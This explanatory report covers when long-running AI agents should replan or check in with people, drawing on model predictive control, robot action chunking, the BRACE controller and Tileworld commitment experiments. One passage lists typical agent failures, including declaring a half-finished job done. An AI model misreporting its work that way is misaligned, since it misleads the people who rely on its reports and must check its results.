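# How often long-running AI agents should replan and check in with people

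## The two decisions an agent faces during a task that takes hours

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools, observing the results and acting again. Its tools might include a web browser, a company database or a command line for running and testing code. Most current agents choose their actions using a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and people now give them tasks that take hours. During such a task, an agent must repeatedly decide whether to keep its plan or make a new one, and whether to continue alone or involve a person.

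A plan is a sequence of steps that the agent writes or computes before carrying them out. Replanning means replacing or revising the rest of the plan during the task. Commitment means continuing with the plan without reconsidering whether it is still the best one. A check-in is any point where the agent stops or reports so that a person can respond. Engineers and computer scientists were working on when to replan and when to check in well before language models existed, in settings as different as chemical plants and office calendars.

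### The agent loop

Nearly all of these systems run the same cycle. The agent reads the situation, chooses an action and observes the result, which becomes part of the situation it reads next. Prakash (2026), in *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, calls this the agentic loop and finds it in both coding agents such as Claude Code and personal assistants such as OpenClaw.

An agent's loop combines an AI model with ordinary software. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents for long tasks, calls the software around the model the "harness". The harness runs the loop, executes the tools, stores notes and retries failed steps. Either the model or the harness can make the two decisions. For example, a programmer can write a rule into the harness that forces a new plan every twenty steps, or can rely on the model to detect when the old plan has stopped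 working.

Suppose a company asks an agent at six one evening to move its billing code from one payment provider to another by morning. The agent reads the code and writes a five-step plan: find every call to the old provider, write matching calls to the new one, carry over customers' saved cards, redirect refunds and subscriptions, and test everything. It then searches the code for the old provider's name and finds it in forty files. It edits the first file, runs a test, reads the error and edits again.

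Around nine o'clock a test fails in a way that no edit will fix. The company has only ever stored tokens that stand in for its customers' card numbers. The old provider issued these tokens, and only it can turn them back into card numbers. The plan's third step depends on the tokens working with any provider. The agent now has to decide whether to replan. It could continue with refunds and come back to the cards later, or stop and work out a different design. For example, it could send new customers to the new provider and keep charging existing ones through the old provider until the two firms have transferred the cards.

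The agent can't tell from the code whether the company would accept that design. Running two providers means paying two sets of fees and perhaps renewing a contract. The agent can either guess or ask the person who assigned the job, who has gone home.

Suppose it asks and waits. At seven in the morning, the person replies that the contract with the old provider ends on Friday. The two-provider design won't work, and the agent has to transfer every card by then or have customers enter their details again. Meanwhile, a colleague in another time zone has rewritten the refund code, so a part of the plan unrelated to the question is also out of date. The person's answer can therefore invalidate the plan, and so can changes made while the agent waits for it. Asking at six, before the person left, would have taken a minute, but the agent had no sign then that there was anything to ask.

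Waits like this one are routine in business tasks. Prakash's running example is an agent that orders stock for a manufacturer. It gets quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order and then waits three weeks for the goods. In the meantime the supplier may raise the price, ask a question or never reply. Prakash's article is about durable execution, a way of programming in which the system records the result of each completed step so that an agent can resume after a crash without repeating those steps. Durable execution does not help with a quote that expires on the second day, and an agent that resumes from the record still needs something to prompt it to check the price again.

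### What each choice costs

Neither replanning nor asking is free, and neither is leaving them out.

| Choice | What it costs | In the billing job |
|---|---|---|
| Replan | Computation, delay, wavering between plans | The agent switches designs all night and finishes none of them |
| Keep the plan | Work done on false assumptions | It rebuilds subscriptions around tokens that the new provider rejects |
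| Check in | The person's time and attention, the agent's waiting | A message interrupts someone's evening, and ten hours pass before the reply |
| Stay silent | Rework, irreversible mistakes | It runs a live test that charges real customers twice |

Wavering is the least obvious of these problems. Each new plan can look slightly better than the last when the agent writes it, but each switch abandons half-built work. An agent that reconsiders after every setback may finish behind one that picked a mediocre design at the start and stuck to it. Replanning may cause a further problem for language-model agents in particular. Chen and colleagues list three typical failures on long tasks: losing track of an earlier decision, drifting from the original goal, and declaring a half-finished job done. Keeping to a written plan probably helps prevent the first two, and every rewrite is a chance to drop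 a requirement. Replanning does little to prevent the third, because an agent that wrongly believes its work is complete has no reason to replan, so somebody else has to check.

The harm from not checking in depends heavily on the agent's next action. If the agent writes bad code in a private copy of the program, someone throws the code away and loses an hour. If it charges a customer twice, the company owes a refund and an apology. If it deletes the old tokens before the transfer, nobody can bring them back. An agent that is equally unsure in all three cases should probably carry on in the first and stop to ask in the last.

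How often an agent should check in depends partly on how disruptive an interruption is compared with an hour of wasted work. Suppose an agent works for ten hours and makes one wrong assumption at a random moment, which spoils everything it does afterwards until a person looks. If it checks in every hour, it loses half an hour of work on average and sends the person ten messages. If it checks in only at the end, it loses five hours on average and sends one message. The best frequency also varies with the time of day, because a message at three in the morning is usually more disruptive than one at three in the afternoon.

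The sum counts every check-in equally, but some take more effort than others. A researcher at METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, argues in a note (METR, 2026) that even if a more capable AI needs half as many human interventions, it will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention will take more human labour. Someone who looks at the billing code after ten hours has to understand ten hours of changes before they can say anything useful. Fewer check-ins are therefore weak evidence that people are spending less time on supervision.

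### Schedules, triggers and three kinds of check-in

A designer can tie both decisions to a fixed schedule. The agent might replan every ten steps (its replanning interval) or send a report every hour. The designer can instead use triggers, which are events or measured conditions that cause the agent to replan or check in, such as a failed test, a changed file, spending above a limit, or a drop in the model's estimate of its chance of success below some threshold.

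Schedules are easy to build and easy for people to plan around, and they catch mistakes the agent doesn't suspect. But their timing doesn't depend on events, so the agent replans when nothing has changed and may work for most of an interval on a plan that failed just after the last review. A trigger takes few resources until it fires and then brings an immediate response, provided that somebody thought to watch for the right thing. In the billing job, the failed card test works well as a trigger, but the colleague's overnight rewrite of the refund code triggers nothing unless the harness monitors the shared code for changes. A designer can combine the two, with triggers for foreseeable problems and an occasional scheduled review for the rest.

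Check-ins require different things from the person. In a confirmation, a person judges whether the work so far is correct, as when the agent shows the new payment calls to the company's engineer, who reads them. In an approval prompt, a person allows or refuses one proposed action, such as sending a live charge through the new provider. A clarifying question asks for information the agent lacks, such as when the old contract ends. The harness can force confirmations and approval prompts by rule, for instance after every completed step or before any command that touches real money. Clarifying questions are harder to force because someone or something must first notice that information is missing.

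An agent usually lacks a good deal of the context for its task. METR notes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that most real work draws on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge and familiarity with the existing code. METR makes its own test tasks self-contained, and compares the people who attempt them to a new hire or a freelancer with little or no background. The billing agent is in roughly the same position, since it can read every line of the program and still not know about Friday.

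A person can also stop an agent without waiting for it to ask, which is called a user interruption. For example, the engineer might glance at the screen, see the agent editing the wrong folder and halt it. This relies on someone watching, and most people won't watch a job they handed over so that they could go home.

### How much agents now do unaided

These decisions already come up every working day inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human intervention, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they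 hand over, so the rise does not measure improvement in the agents alone.

The timing of help matters a great deal when agents succeed at an average of 46% of such tasks, because they fail too often to be left alone but succeed often enough that people don't have to watch every step. The success rate also varies widely by task. EconoTimes reports that between August and mid-October, OpenAI put unaided success at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs and serves models. A rule for check-ins that suits the monitoring would leave the coding badly undersupervised.

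OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) used an AI classifier to sort past sessions by outcome. Among successful tasks of four to eight hours over the previous six months, more than half had involved at least one human intervention. According to the same report, by mid-August the research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, counting eight hours to the day. With that many agent hours, people can't watch them constantly.

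The task lengths in these percentages are the hours a person needs, so they measure how hard a task is, not how long the agent runs. METR's best-known measure, an agent's 50% time horizon, is likewise the length of task, in hours of expert human work, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions and can often write in one go what a programmer would build up by trial and error. A "three-hour task" may therefore take an agent well under three hours.

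A task can also take an agent longer than the work would take a person. A stock order might fill one afternoon of a buyer's time, yet Prakash's agent has the order open for more than three weeks, nearly all of it waiting. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) estimates that by May 2026 about a quarter of sampled individual users of Codex, its coding agent, had made at least one request worth more than eight hours of human work. An AI judge made those estimates from transcripts, and OpenAI calls them directional. The report separately gives running time, added up across agents working in parallel. By that measure, the heaviest 1% of users inside the company regularly generated over 60 hours of agent work in a single day. Anthropic has measured how long its coding agent, Claude Code, runs before it stops.

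Human hours are often the least useful of these measures for replanning and check-ins. How stale a plan can get depends on elapsed time, including time spent waiting for replies. How many chances the agent has to go wrong depends more on the number of actions it takes in sequence, which is what Chen and colleagues mean by a task's horizon. According to the METR note, none of METR's test tasks involves back-and-forth with a human, so even a time horizon of three years would not show whether the agent could do a three-year project alone or only with the feedback a manager normally gives.

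## Model predictive control: controllers that replan at every step

Model predictive control, the best-known approach to replanning among engineers who run chemical plants, makes a new plan at every step. The controller computes a short plan for steering a physical process, carries out only the first action, and plans again from the state the process has reached. *Nominal Model Predictive Control* (Grüne, 2013) traces the idea to 1963. Researchers reinvented it several times that decade, but it had little effect until the 1970s, when computers became fast enough to use it on chemical processes, which change slowly. *C21 Model Predictive Control* (Cannon, 2023), a set of Oxford lecture notes, calls it arguably the most widespread advanced control method in industry.

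### Plan many steps, carry out one

Suppose a controller has to keep the liquid in a tank at 80 °C. It repeats the following loop:

1. Measure the state, meaning the numbers that describe the process now (here, the temperature).
2. Use a model of the tank to find the sequence of N heating and cooling actions with the lowest predicted cost.
3. Carry out the first action and drop the rest.
4. Measure again and plan the next N steps from there.

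N is the planning horizon. The end of the plan moves one step further into the future each time the controller replans, so engineers also call the method receding-horizon control.

In the second step the controller solves an optimisation problem. Write x(j) for the state after j steps and u(j) for the action taken then. In Grüne's general form, the controller chooses u(0) to u(N−1) to minimise

ℓ(x(0), u(0)) + ℓ(x(1), u(1)) + … + ℓ(x(N−1), u(N−1)) + F(x(N))

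where x(j+1) = f(x(j), u(j)), and every state and action stays within set limits.

The model f predicts the next state from the current state and action. The cost ℓ applies at every step, and F is an optional extra cost on the plan's final state. Cannon mostly uses a quadratic cost, which is a weighted sum of the squared distance from the target and the squared size of the action. The limits cover things such as how far a valve can open or the temperature at which the tank becomes dangerous.

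The loop can still work when the model is fairly wrong. Suppose the tank is at 70 °C, the target is 80 °C, and the model predicts that each unit of heat warms the tank by one degree, when the real gain is only 0.8 degrees. Ignoring heat loss, a controller that tries to close the whole gap at once applies ten units, and the tank reaches 78 °C. It would stay there if the controller never measured again. If the controller does measure again, it finds a gap of two degrees and applies two more units, which brings the tank to 79.6 °C, and the next round brings it to 79.92 °C. Each round removes 80% of the remaining error, although nobody has corrected the model. But if a unit of heat really warmed the tank by more than two degrees, each correction would overshoot by more than the gap it was meant to close, and the temperature would swing further from the target every time.

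Frequent replanning doesn't make up for a plan that doesn't look far enough ahead. Grüne shows that without special conditions on the end of the plan, the process is guaranteed to settle at its target only if the horizon, or how far ahead the controller plans, is long enough. As the horizon grows, the guaranteed performance approaches that of the best possible plan with an infinite horizon. How far ahead to plan and how often to replan are therefore separate choices.

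Cannon notes that the interval between plans must also be at least as long as the time needed to compute one, and ideally much longer. For a linear model with ten variables and a hundred constraints, an ordinary solver needs about two milliseconds. For a nonlinear problem of balancing an inverted pendulum, also with ten variables, Cannon gives a typical time of ten seconds, which is long enough for the pendulum to fall over. While the controller computes a new plan, it keeps carrying out the old one.

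### How long to wait when each plan has a price

Standard model predictive control does not penalize planning, as long as the computation fits into the interval. A language model's plan costs money and takes time, so it makes sense to ask how many steps to take between plans. The following example is this report's own calculation.

A quantity starts on target and drifts by random noise of variance s per step. Each replan returns it to the target and costs c. A deviation costs a for each squared unit, counted at the end of every step, before any correction. After j steps without a replan, the expected squared deviation is j·s. If the agent replans every k steps, the average of j over the interval is (k+1)/2, and the total cost per step is

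a·s·(k+1)/2 + c/k

As the interval gets longer, the first term grows and the second shrinks. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best interval, k = √(2c/(a·s)). With a = s = 1 and c = 8, the best interval is four steps.

| Steps between replans (k) | Cost of deviation | Cost of replanning | Total per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 4 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 4.5 | 1 | 5.5 |
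| 16 | 8.5 | 0.5 | 9 |

Replanning at every step is as bad here as replanning every sixteen steps. But the curve is flat near its minimum, and halving or doubling the best interval raises the total by only 22%. A designer who knows c and s only roughly can therefore still choose a decent interval.

The best interval changes slowly because of the square root. If c quadruples, the agent should wait twice as long between replans, and if the noise variance quadruples, it should wait half as long. When c is below a·s, replanning at every step is best, as in a chemical plant with a two-millisecond solver. A later section gives the corresponding formula for check-ins with a person.

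The example favors replanning because every replan fully repairs the deviation and takes no time. It also leaves out the harm from wavering. A fixed penalty for that would raise c and lengthen the interval.

### Replanning when something has moved

The formula schedules actions by elapsed time, regardless of how far the quantity has drifted. With event-triggered control, the controller instead acts only when the deviation passes a set limit.

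*Comparison of Riemann and Lebesgue sampling for first order stochastic systems* (Åström and Bernhardsson, 2002) showed that Lebesgue sampling performs better than regular sampling for some simple systems. Lebesgue sampling takes a measurement when the signal crosses a set level, rather than at fixed time intervals. Engineers still mostly use fixed intervals. *Systems with Lebesgue sampling* (Åström and Bernhardsson, 2003) attributes this to mathematical convenience, because regularly sampled systems can be described by equations with constant coefficients, which are far easier to analyse.

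Suppose the noise in the example above is a coin flip that moves the quantity up or down by one at each step, and the agent replans whenever the quantity is two units from the target. By this report's own calculation, the agent then replans every four steps on average, as often as under the best fixed schedule, but the deviation cost falls from 2.5 to 1.5 per step and the total cost from 4.5 to 3.5. With a threshold of three units, the agent replans every nine steps on average, and the total falls further, to about 3.2.

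The threshold's advantage over a clock depends on the drift being unpredictable. If the quantity moved by the same amount in the same direction at every step, the threshold would trigger replans at regular intervals, and a clock set to that interval would work just as well. Measurement must also take little effort, because an agent using a threshold has to measure at every step, while one using a clock measures only when it replans. In the example, a penalty of more than about 1.3 per measurement, roughly a sixth of the penalty for a replan, would cancel the gain. The penalty for reading a thermometer would be far lower, but a language-model agent may have to read most of what it would need for a new plan just to check whether the old one still holds.

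The trigger also works only if the problem shows up as a deviation in what the controller measures. A temperature threshold does not detect a leak. If the thermometer sticks at 80 °C, the trigger never fires, and nothing else prompts the controller to check.

### Robots that move while the model computes

Large neural networks now control some robots, and they have brought back the problem of slow solvers. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. It is usually too slow to compute each movement separately, so it outputs a "chunk", a short sequence of actions that the robot carries out before the next chunk is ready. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) describes finishing the computation within one control step as practically unattainable for such a model.

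Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, describe the trade-off in how much of each chunk to carry out. Their robots run on a model from the company Physical Intelligence that outputs one second of movement at a time, as 50 actions of 20 milliseconds each. The usual practice is to carry out about half a chunk and then generate another. Carrying out more makes the robot slow to respond to anything new. Carrying out less makes it jerky, because chunks computed a moment apart may follow different strategies and the robot wavers between them. For example, an arm may be able to reach past an obstacle from above or below. If the old chunk goes over the obstacle and the new one goes under it, a robot that switches halfway lurches from one path to the other.

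Real-time chunking starts computing the next chunk of actions while the robot is still carrying out the current one. It uses the longest recent delay to estimate how many actions the robot will complete before the new chunk is ready, and freezes those actions because it will be too late to change them. It then fills in the rest of the new chunk to fit the frozen part, much as an image generator fills in a missing corner of a picture. In one illustration with a delay of four steps, the first four actions of the new chunk are fixed, the next seven may depart increasingly from the old plan, and the last five are entirely new.

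Black and colleagues tested real-time chunking on 12 simulated tasks that involve throwing, catching and balancing, with 2,048 trials for each data point. With this method, success always improved as the robot replanned more often. A simpler method that jumped to each new chunk as it arrived did not improve steadily. Much of the penalty for frequent replanning in these tasks therefore came from inconsistency between successive plans, which a planner can avoid by taking account of what the robot has already committed to.

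They then ran six tasks, including lighting a candle with a match and folding shirts, in 480 episodes on real two-armed robots. With 100 or 200 milliseconds of added delay, real-time chunking completed work at the same rate as before, while the standard method of pausing between chunks got steadily slower. Methods that averaged overlapping chunks shook the robot hard enough to trigger its safety stop. Each combination of task, method and delay had only ten trials, so the results for single tasks are rough, but real-time chunking's overall advantage was statistically significant at both added delays.

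A robot can move smoothly and still react slowly. *πR²* (2026), which proposes a more reactive design, points out that a robot committed to even part of a chunk of actions can't respond to what its sensors pick up in the meantime.

### A score for how stale a plan has become

Language models that choose a robot's goals take seconds to respond, while the chunk models take a fraction of a second. Zheng, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Reflex First, Reflect Later*, measured the effect of this delay in HAZARD, a simulator in which an agent rescues valuable objects from a fire, flood or strong wind. They kept the simulation running while the agent stood still and waited for the language model, whereas many simulators pause until the model has finished.

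The ranking of agents changed when the world kept running. In the fire scenes, an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet saved 77% of the available value with the world frozen, the best result of any agent, but 10% with the world running. GPT-5 fell from 73% to 35%, and the older, faster GPT-3.5 fell from 65% to 44%. A set of simple rules without a language model went from 33% to 35%. Averaged over all three hazards, Claude 3.7 took 13 seconds per decision and completed four actions per episode, while GPT-3.5 completed eleven.

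Zheng and colleagues' remedy has the language model write an ordered list of objects to rescue, which the agent then works through without further calls. A staleness score determines when to throw the list away. It compares the present with a snapshot from when the model wrote the list:

staleness = λ₁ × time passed + λ₂ × agent's movement + λ₃ × changes in objects + λ₄ × change in the hazard

The λs are weights. The third term counts objects that have moved, gone out of sight or already been rescued, giving more weight to valuable ones. The fourth is the average change across a map of the hazard. When the score reaches 0.6, the agent asks for a new list. This is event-triggered control with a custom measure of deviation, although the time term makes the trigger depend partly on elapsed time.

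With the list and the score, the agent saved 40% of the value on average across the three hazards, and 44% when a second language model checked its actions in the background. The best ordinary language-model agent saved 25%, but part of that gap comes from training. Zheng and colleagues had fine-tuned the GPT-3.5 model behind their method on 1,000 examples from GPT-5, and the same training alone raised an ordinary GPT-3.5 agent from 25% to 35%. They also didn't compare the score with a plain schedule, so the experiment is stronger evidence for keeping a plan for several steps than for using the score to decide when to end it.

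In one fire scene, the GPT-5 agent kept changing which object it was going for and lost time. The agent with a fixed list did much better there, although it walked past nearby objects because they came later in the list.

### BRACE: limits on when to replan and how much to spend

A trigger can also fire too often. Liu, You and colleagues (2026), in *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck*, studied robots and drones whose language-model planner receives the whole task history each time it replans. As the history grows, each replan takes longer than the last. In a navigation task with eight agents, one replan used about 39,000 tokens (word fragments) of input and took 30 seconds. The delay can cause further failures, which trigger more replanning.

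Their controller, BRACE, treats a trigger as a request that it may refuse. It allows a replan only if three conditions hold:

- a trigger has fired, either on a schedule or because of a failure or hazard;
- at least δ steps have passed since the last call to the planner (the cooldown);
- the agent has followed its current plan for at least ω steps (the commit window).

Repeated failures can override the last two. When BRACE allows a replan, it limits the length of the planner's input and sets a deadline for the answer. A companion program trims the history to fit. In the eight-agent task, trimming shortened a replan to 11 seconds, and success barely changed, from 80% to 79%.

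On a real robot arm, fewer replans went with more success. Liu and colleagues ran 25 episodes of each combination below.

| Task | Method | Replans per episode | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up fruit | One plan, never revised | 0 | 8% |
| Picking up fruit | Replanning without limits | 3.4 | 24% |
| Picking up fruit | BRACE | 1.9 | 40% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | One plan, never revised | 0 | 0% |
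| Pushing a T-shaped block | Replanning without limits | 3.8 | 12% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | BRACE | 2.2 | 32% |

Replanning less often may not have caused the improvement, because BRACE also shortened the planner's input, which sped up each replan, and episodes that go well need less replanning. In a hard simulated task where robots pass a shoe to each other, BRACE replanned more often than the unlimited version, 37 times per episode against 30, and succeeded in 80% of episodes, while the unlimited version never succeeded.

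Liu and colleagues tested the parts of the controller separately in a simplified simulation, built so that constant replanning and deadlock would be the main dangers. Without BRACE, the agent called the planner 167 times per episode and succeeded 5% of the time. With BRACE, it made 14 calls and succeeded 98% of the time. The best result came with the cooldown and the commit window both set to zero. A cooldown of three steps lowered success to 82%, and a commit window of two steps lowered it to 75%. In this simulation, success depended most on how quickly the controller detected that the agent was stuck. The agent succeeded 98% of the time when the controller required one step of evidence, and 7% when it required five.

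Replanning sometimes does not improve the success rate. On an easy navigation task, an agent that never replanned and one that replanned four or five times per episode both succeeded in 53.3% of episodes. The agent that replanned took about 17 seconds to run each episode, compared with a tenth of a second for the one that didn't.

In *Multimodal Embodied Agents*, a survey of agents that operate computers and robots, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) say that how long an agent should act before it looks again and replans is still an open problem. They doubt that any fixed horizon will work. A robot arm moving through empty space can commit for longer than one touching a fragile object, and an irreversible action justifies looking again sooner. They propose judging solutions by reaction delay, wasted actions and computation as well as by success, since an agent that replans constantly may succeed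 just as often as one that replans less, but use more computation.

### Where the comparison with software breaks down

The mathematics of model predictive control requires a cost function that is zero at the target and rises with distance from it. It also requires the full state of the process, so engineers must estimate whatever their sensors don't measure, which Grüne lists as a disadvantage of the method. A tank easily meets both requirements, but the billing job from the previous section doesn't meet either.

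No number measures how far that job is from done. The agent could count the files it has edited, but it might finish thirty-nine of forty before learning that the new provider rejects the stored card tokens, and then have more work left than it expected at the start. Trouble in software also tends to come in jumps, whereas the replanning formula assumes a steady build-up of small errors. A colleague's overnight rewrite, large or small, may ruin the plan or leave it untouched. Without usable values for a or s, the formula can't give the length of the interval, but it still shows whether the interval should grow or shrink when planning takes fewer resources or the surroundings get busier.

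The lack of a reliable model is a less serious problem. The robots that Black and colleagues tested had no explicit physics model or cost function, only behaviour learned from examples, but replanning more often still helped in their simulations. A software agent can often do without prediction by trying an edit in a private copy, running the tests and undoing the edit if they fail. Chen, Yang and colleagues note that agents working on computers can sometimes return to an earlier state this way, but that outside services and irreversible transactions may rule it out.

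A designer could build a staleness score for a software agent's plan from the hours since the agent wrote it, the files other people have changed since then and the tests that have newly failed. The weights would be largely guesswork. Zheng and colleagues' simulator gave each object a value of one or five, so they could favour the valuable ones, but nobody has set a value on the refund code relative to the saved cards. The score would also miss anything outside its inputs, such as a contract that ends on Friday.

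The remaining option is to let the language model judge whether its plan is still working. Researchers have rarely tested that ability. Of the 64 benchmarks that Chen, Yang and colleagues reviewed, only three explicitly measure whether an agent can tell if its own actions have succeeded.

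## Tileworld: when sticking to a plan beats reconsidering it

An agent takes time to judge whether its plan still works, and the world can change in the meantime. The philosopher Michael Bratman built a theory of human intention around this problem in the 1980s. AI researchers turned the theory into an agent design and tested the design in Tileworld, a simulated grid where they could compare agents that stuck to their plans with agents that repeatedly reconsidered them.

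Bratman's *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) gives two reasons why people form intentions about the future instead of deciding what to do when the time comes. Deliberation takes time, so it helps to do some of it in advance. Intentions also help with coordination. Someone who has settled on flying home on Sunday evening can stop comparing flights, work out how to reach the airport, and tell their spouse when to expect them. None of this works if the traveller reconsiders the trip every hour.

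Bratman therefore treats keeping an intention as the default, sometimes even when new information arrives. A person can reasonably carry out an intention they would have dropped on reflection, because reflecting would have taken more time and effort than the better option was worth. People also rarely deliberate about whether to deliberate. They rely on habits, which Bratman judges by their long-run results.

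Bratman makes an exception for people. If it becomes obvious that dropping the plan is worth the trouble, a reasonable person drops it, whatever their habits. Bratman conjectures that the designer of an AI system may not need this exception. The designer can install whichever policy works best over the long run, even if that policy sometimes keeps the agent on a plan that is plainly worse than an alternative.

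### A filter and an override

*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) turned the theory into a design for an artificial agent. In this design, a filter drops any new option that conflicts with the agent's current plans before the agent spends time weighing it. An override runs alongside the filter and lists the conditions under which the agent weighs a conflicting option anyway. Even then, the agent may decide to keep its plan.

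In the billing job from the first section, the filter would drop the idea of rewriting the whole payment system in another language. Any failed test involving real customers' cards might trigger the override.

Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious when a conflicting option makes it reconsider, and bold when it carries on without reconsidering. They illustrate both with an imaginary repair robot, Rosie, which sets out to fix a terminal's faulty screen. Rosie assumes the picture tube has burned out and brings a new one.

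| What Rosie finds | Does Rosie reconsider? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The contrast is turned off | Yes | Rosie turns it up and saves a tube, so caution pays |
| Repairing the old tube would be slightly better than replacing it | Yes | Rosie repairs it, but the comparison cost more than it gained |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Yes | Rosie replaces it as planned and has wasted the deliberation |
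| There is a spare tube, worse than the one Rosie brought | No | Rosie loses nothing, so boldness pays |
| There is a slightly better spare, and comparing the two is easy | No | Rosie misses a cheap improvement |
| There is a slightly better spare, but comparing the two would hold up important jobs | No | Rosie uses the worse tube and still comes out ahead |

In the last and least intuitive case, Rosie knowingly passes over an option that deliberation would have favoured. Bratman and colleagues hold that this does not count against the design.

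No setting of the override gets all six cases right. If tubes are expensive, Rosie should probably reconsider whenever there is an alternative to using one, even though this will waste time on some old tubes that need replacing anyway. If one tube is nearly as good as another, Rosie should ignore spares and accept missing an occasional bargain. Making the override less sensitive reduces wasted deliberation but misses more opportunities. Bratman and colleagues also point out that a perfect override would make deliberation redundant. If it fired only when the agent would go on to make a worthwhile change, the agent could adopt the new option without deliberating.

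### Bold and cautious agents on a grid

Pollack and Ringuette (1990) built a simulator, described in *Introducing the Tileworld*, to test how sensitive the override should be. An agent moves around a square grid with obstacles, pushing tiles into holes. Each hole has a score that the agent earns by filling it. Holes appear and vanish while the agent works, so it may set off for a hole that is gone by the time it arrives, or pass up a better one that has just opened nearby.

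One version of the agent chose between holes with a formula for a hole's likely value:

likely value = score / (distance from agent to hole + 2 × distance from hole to each tile needed, summed)

The 2 accounts for the trip to the tile and back, so the formula gives roughly the points earned per step of travel. The override used a simpler test, firing when the new hole's score exceeded the current hole's by more than a threshold v that the experimenter set. With a very low v, the agent deliberates about every new hole.

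The quick test and the full formula can give different answers. Suppose the agent is heading for a hole worth 12 points that is 4 steps away and needs two tiles, one 3 steps from the hole and the other 1 step from it. The hole's likely value is 12 / (4 + 6 + 2) = 1. Then a hole worth 10 points opens 3 steps from the agent. It needs one tile, which is 1 step from the hole, so its likely value is 10 / (3 + 2) = 2. With v at zero, the new hole doesn't trigger the override because its score is lower, although the agent would earn points twice as fast by switching.

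Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, ran the best-known Tileworld experiments, using a simplified grid. They removed the tiles, so an agent scored just by reaching a hole. It could see every hole instantly, and it planned a route to one hole at a time. They controlled how fast the world changed by adjusting the speed of its clock relative to the agent's, and they made the agent stand still for a set time whenever it planned. They measured effectiveness as the points an agent earned divided by the points available.

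Kinny and Georgeff replaced the override with a count of steps, which changed the meaning of Bratman's terms. Their cautious agent reconsidered after every step, their bold agent only after finishing its plan, and an agent in between after a fixed number of steps.

Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, and cautious agents did better when it changed very fast. The time planning takes also matters. Suppose a hole is ten steps away, each step takes one unit of time, and making a plan takes four. A bold agent plans once and arrives after 14 units. A cautious agent plans before every step and arrives after 50. If planning takes no time, both arrive after ten. But if the hole vanishes after three steps, the bold agent walks seven more steps to an empty square, while the cautious one turns away immediately.

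Agents can avoid much of this waste by reconsidering when particular events occur. Kinny and Georgeff also tested bold agents that reconsidered when something relevant happened, such as the target hole disappearing. These agents did better than ones that followed their plans blindly. This approach is close to event-triggered control, except that the trigger is a hole disappearing rather than a temperature reaching a limit.

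### Commitment helps most at middling speeds

In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the comparison in a richer Tileworld and restored the original filter. The first version had given agents little to deliberate about, since every goal was a hole and every way of filling it earned the same score. The new version had fuel to manage, stockpiles to build and tiles of different shapes, which earned more points in matching holes. Pollack tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of each combination. Each trial lasted 80,000 ticks, where a tick is the time the agent takes to move one unit of distance.

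The more committed agents tended to score higher. The gap between the most and least committed agents was not very large, but it was statistically significant at every rate of change except the slowest and fastest.

At the slowest rate, scores varied widely between trials because an agent could sometimes complete every task regardless of its policy. At the fastest rate, both agents completed only a few tasks and scored very poorly.

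Between the extremes, the advantage of commitment rose, peaked and fell as the world sped up. Pollack attributes this to two opposing effects. In a faster world, more options appear and there is less time to weigh them, so ignoring most of them helps more. But the agent also completes a smaller share of the available tasks, so each missed opportunity hurts more. Past a certain point, more commitment stopped helping and more caution stopped hurting.

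Pollack's most committed agent never did worse on average than the least committed one, whereas Kinny and Georgeff's cautious agents won in very fast worlds. Both results can hold because the agents were designed differently. Pollack's committed agent had a filter with an override, so it could still consider an important change, unlike Kinny and Georgeff's bold agents, which only counted steps. Pollack's least committed agent also had to interrupt its actions to weigh every change it perceived, which would slow it down a lot in a fast world.

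Neither experiment gives a rate of change at which a software agent should switch policy. Pollack deliberately made the grid artificial to control one condition at a time. Pollack expects a similar curve in other domains, with the position of the peak depending on how much an agent loses by reasoning compared with how much it loses by missing opportunities. Locating the peak for an agent that edits code would require measuring both losses.

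### Deliberating only when it would change something

The experiments so far fixed each agent's policy in advance. A better agent would reconsider more in some situations than in others. Michael Wooldridge and Simon Parsons proposed a standard for judging such an agent. As *Robots with the Best of Intentions* (Parsons, Pettersson and colleagues, 1999) summarises it, an agent deliberates optimally if it deliberates whenever doing so would change its intentions, and at no other time.

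An agent can't apply this standard directly, because it would have to deliberate to find out whether deliberation would change an intention. The standard also ignores the time thinking takes. Rosie's decision to compare repair with replacement counts as correct under the standard because it changed the plan, even though it wasted time overall.

An agent can watch for a sign that its intention might change, if the sign takes little computation to check. Parsons and colleagues simulated a robot, Milou, that collects potato crisps from two rooms in a factory. Its navigation software rates the current route's adequacy from 0 to 1, ten times a second, and a drop in the rating prompts the robot to reconsider which room to visit. When Milou found the door to room A closed, the rating fell to 0. The software found another route through a cluttered corridor but rated it only about 0.2, so Milou went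 to room B first.

Later, Milou returned to room A and found the door still closed. The rating dropped again and Milou reconsidered, but this time there was no other room to visit, so it kept its intention and took the corridor. By the standard, the first deliberation was right and the second was a mistake, although the same signal prompted both. The signal also covered only trouble with the current route, so a door opening onto a shortcut would not prompt Milou to reconsider.

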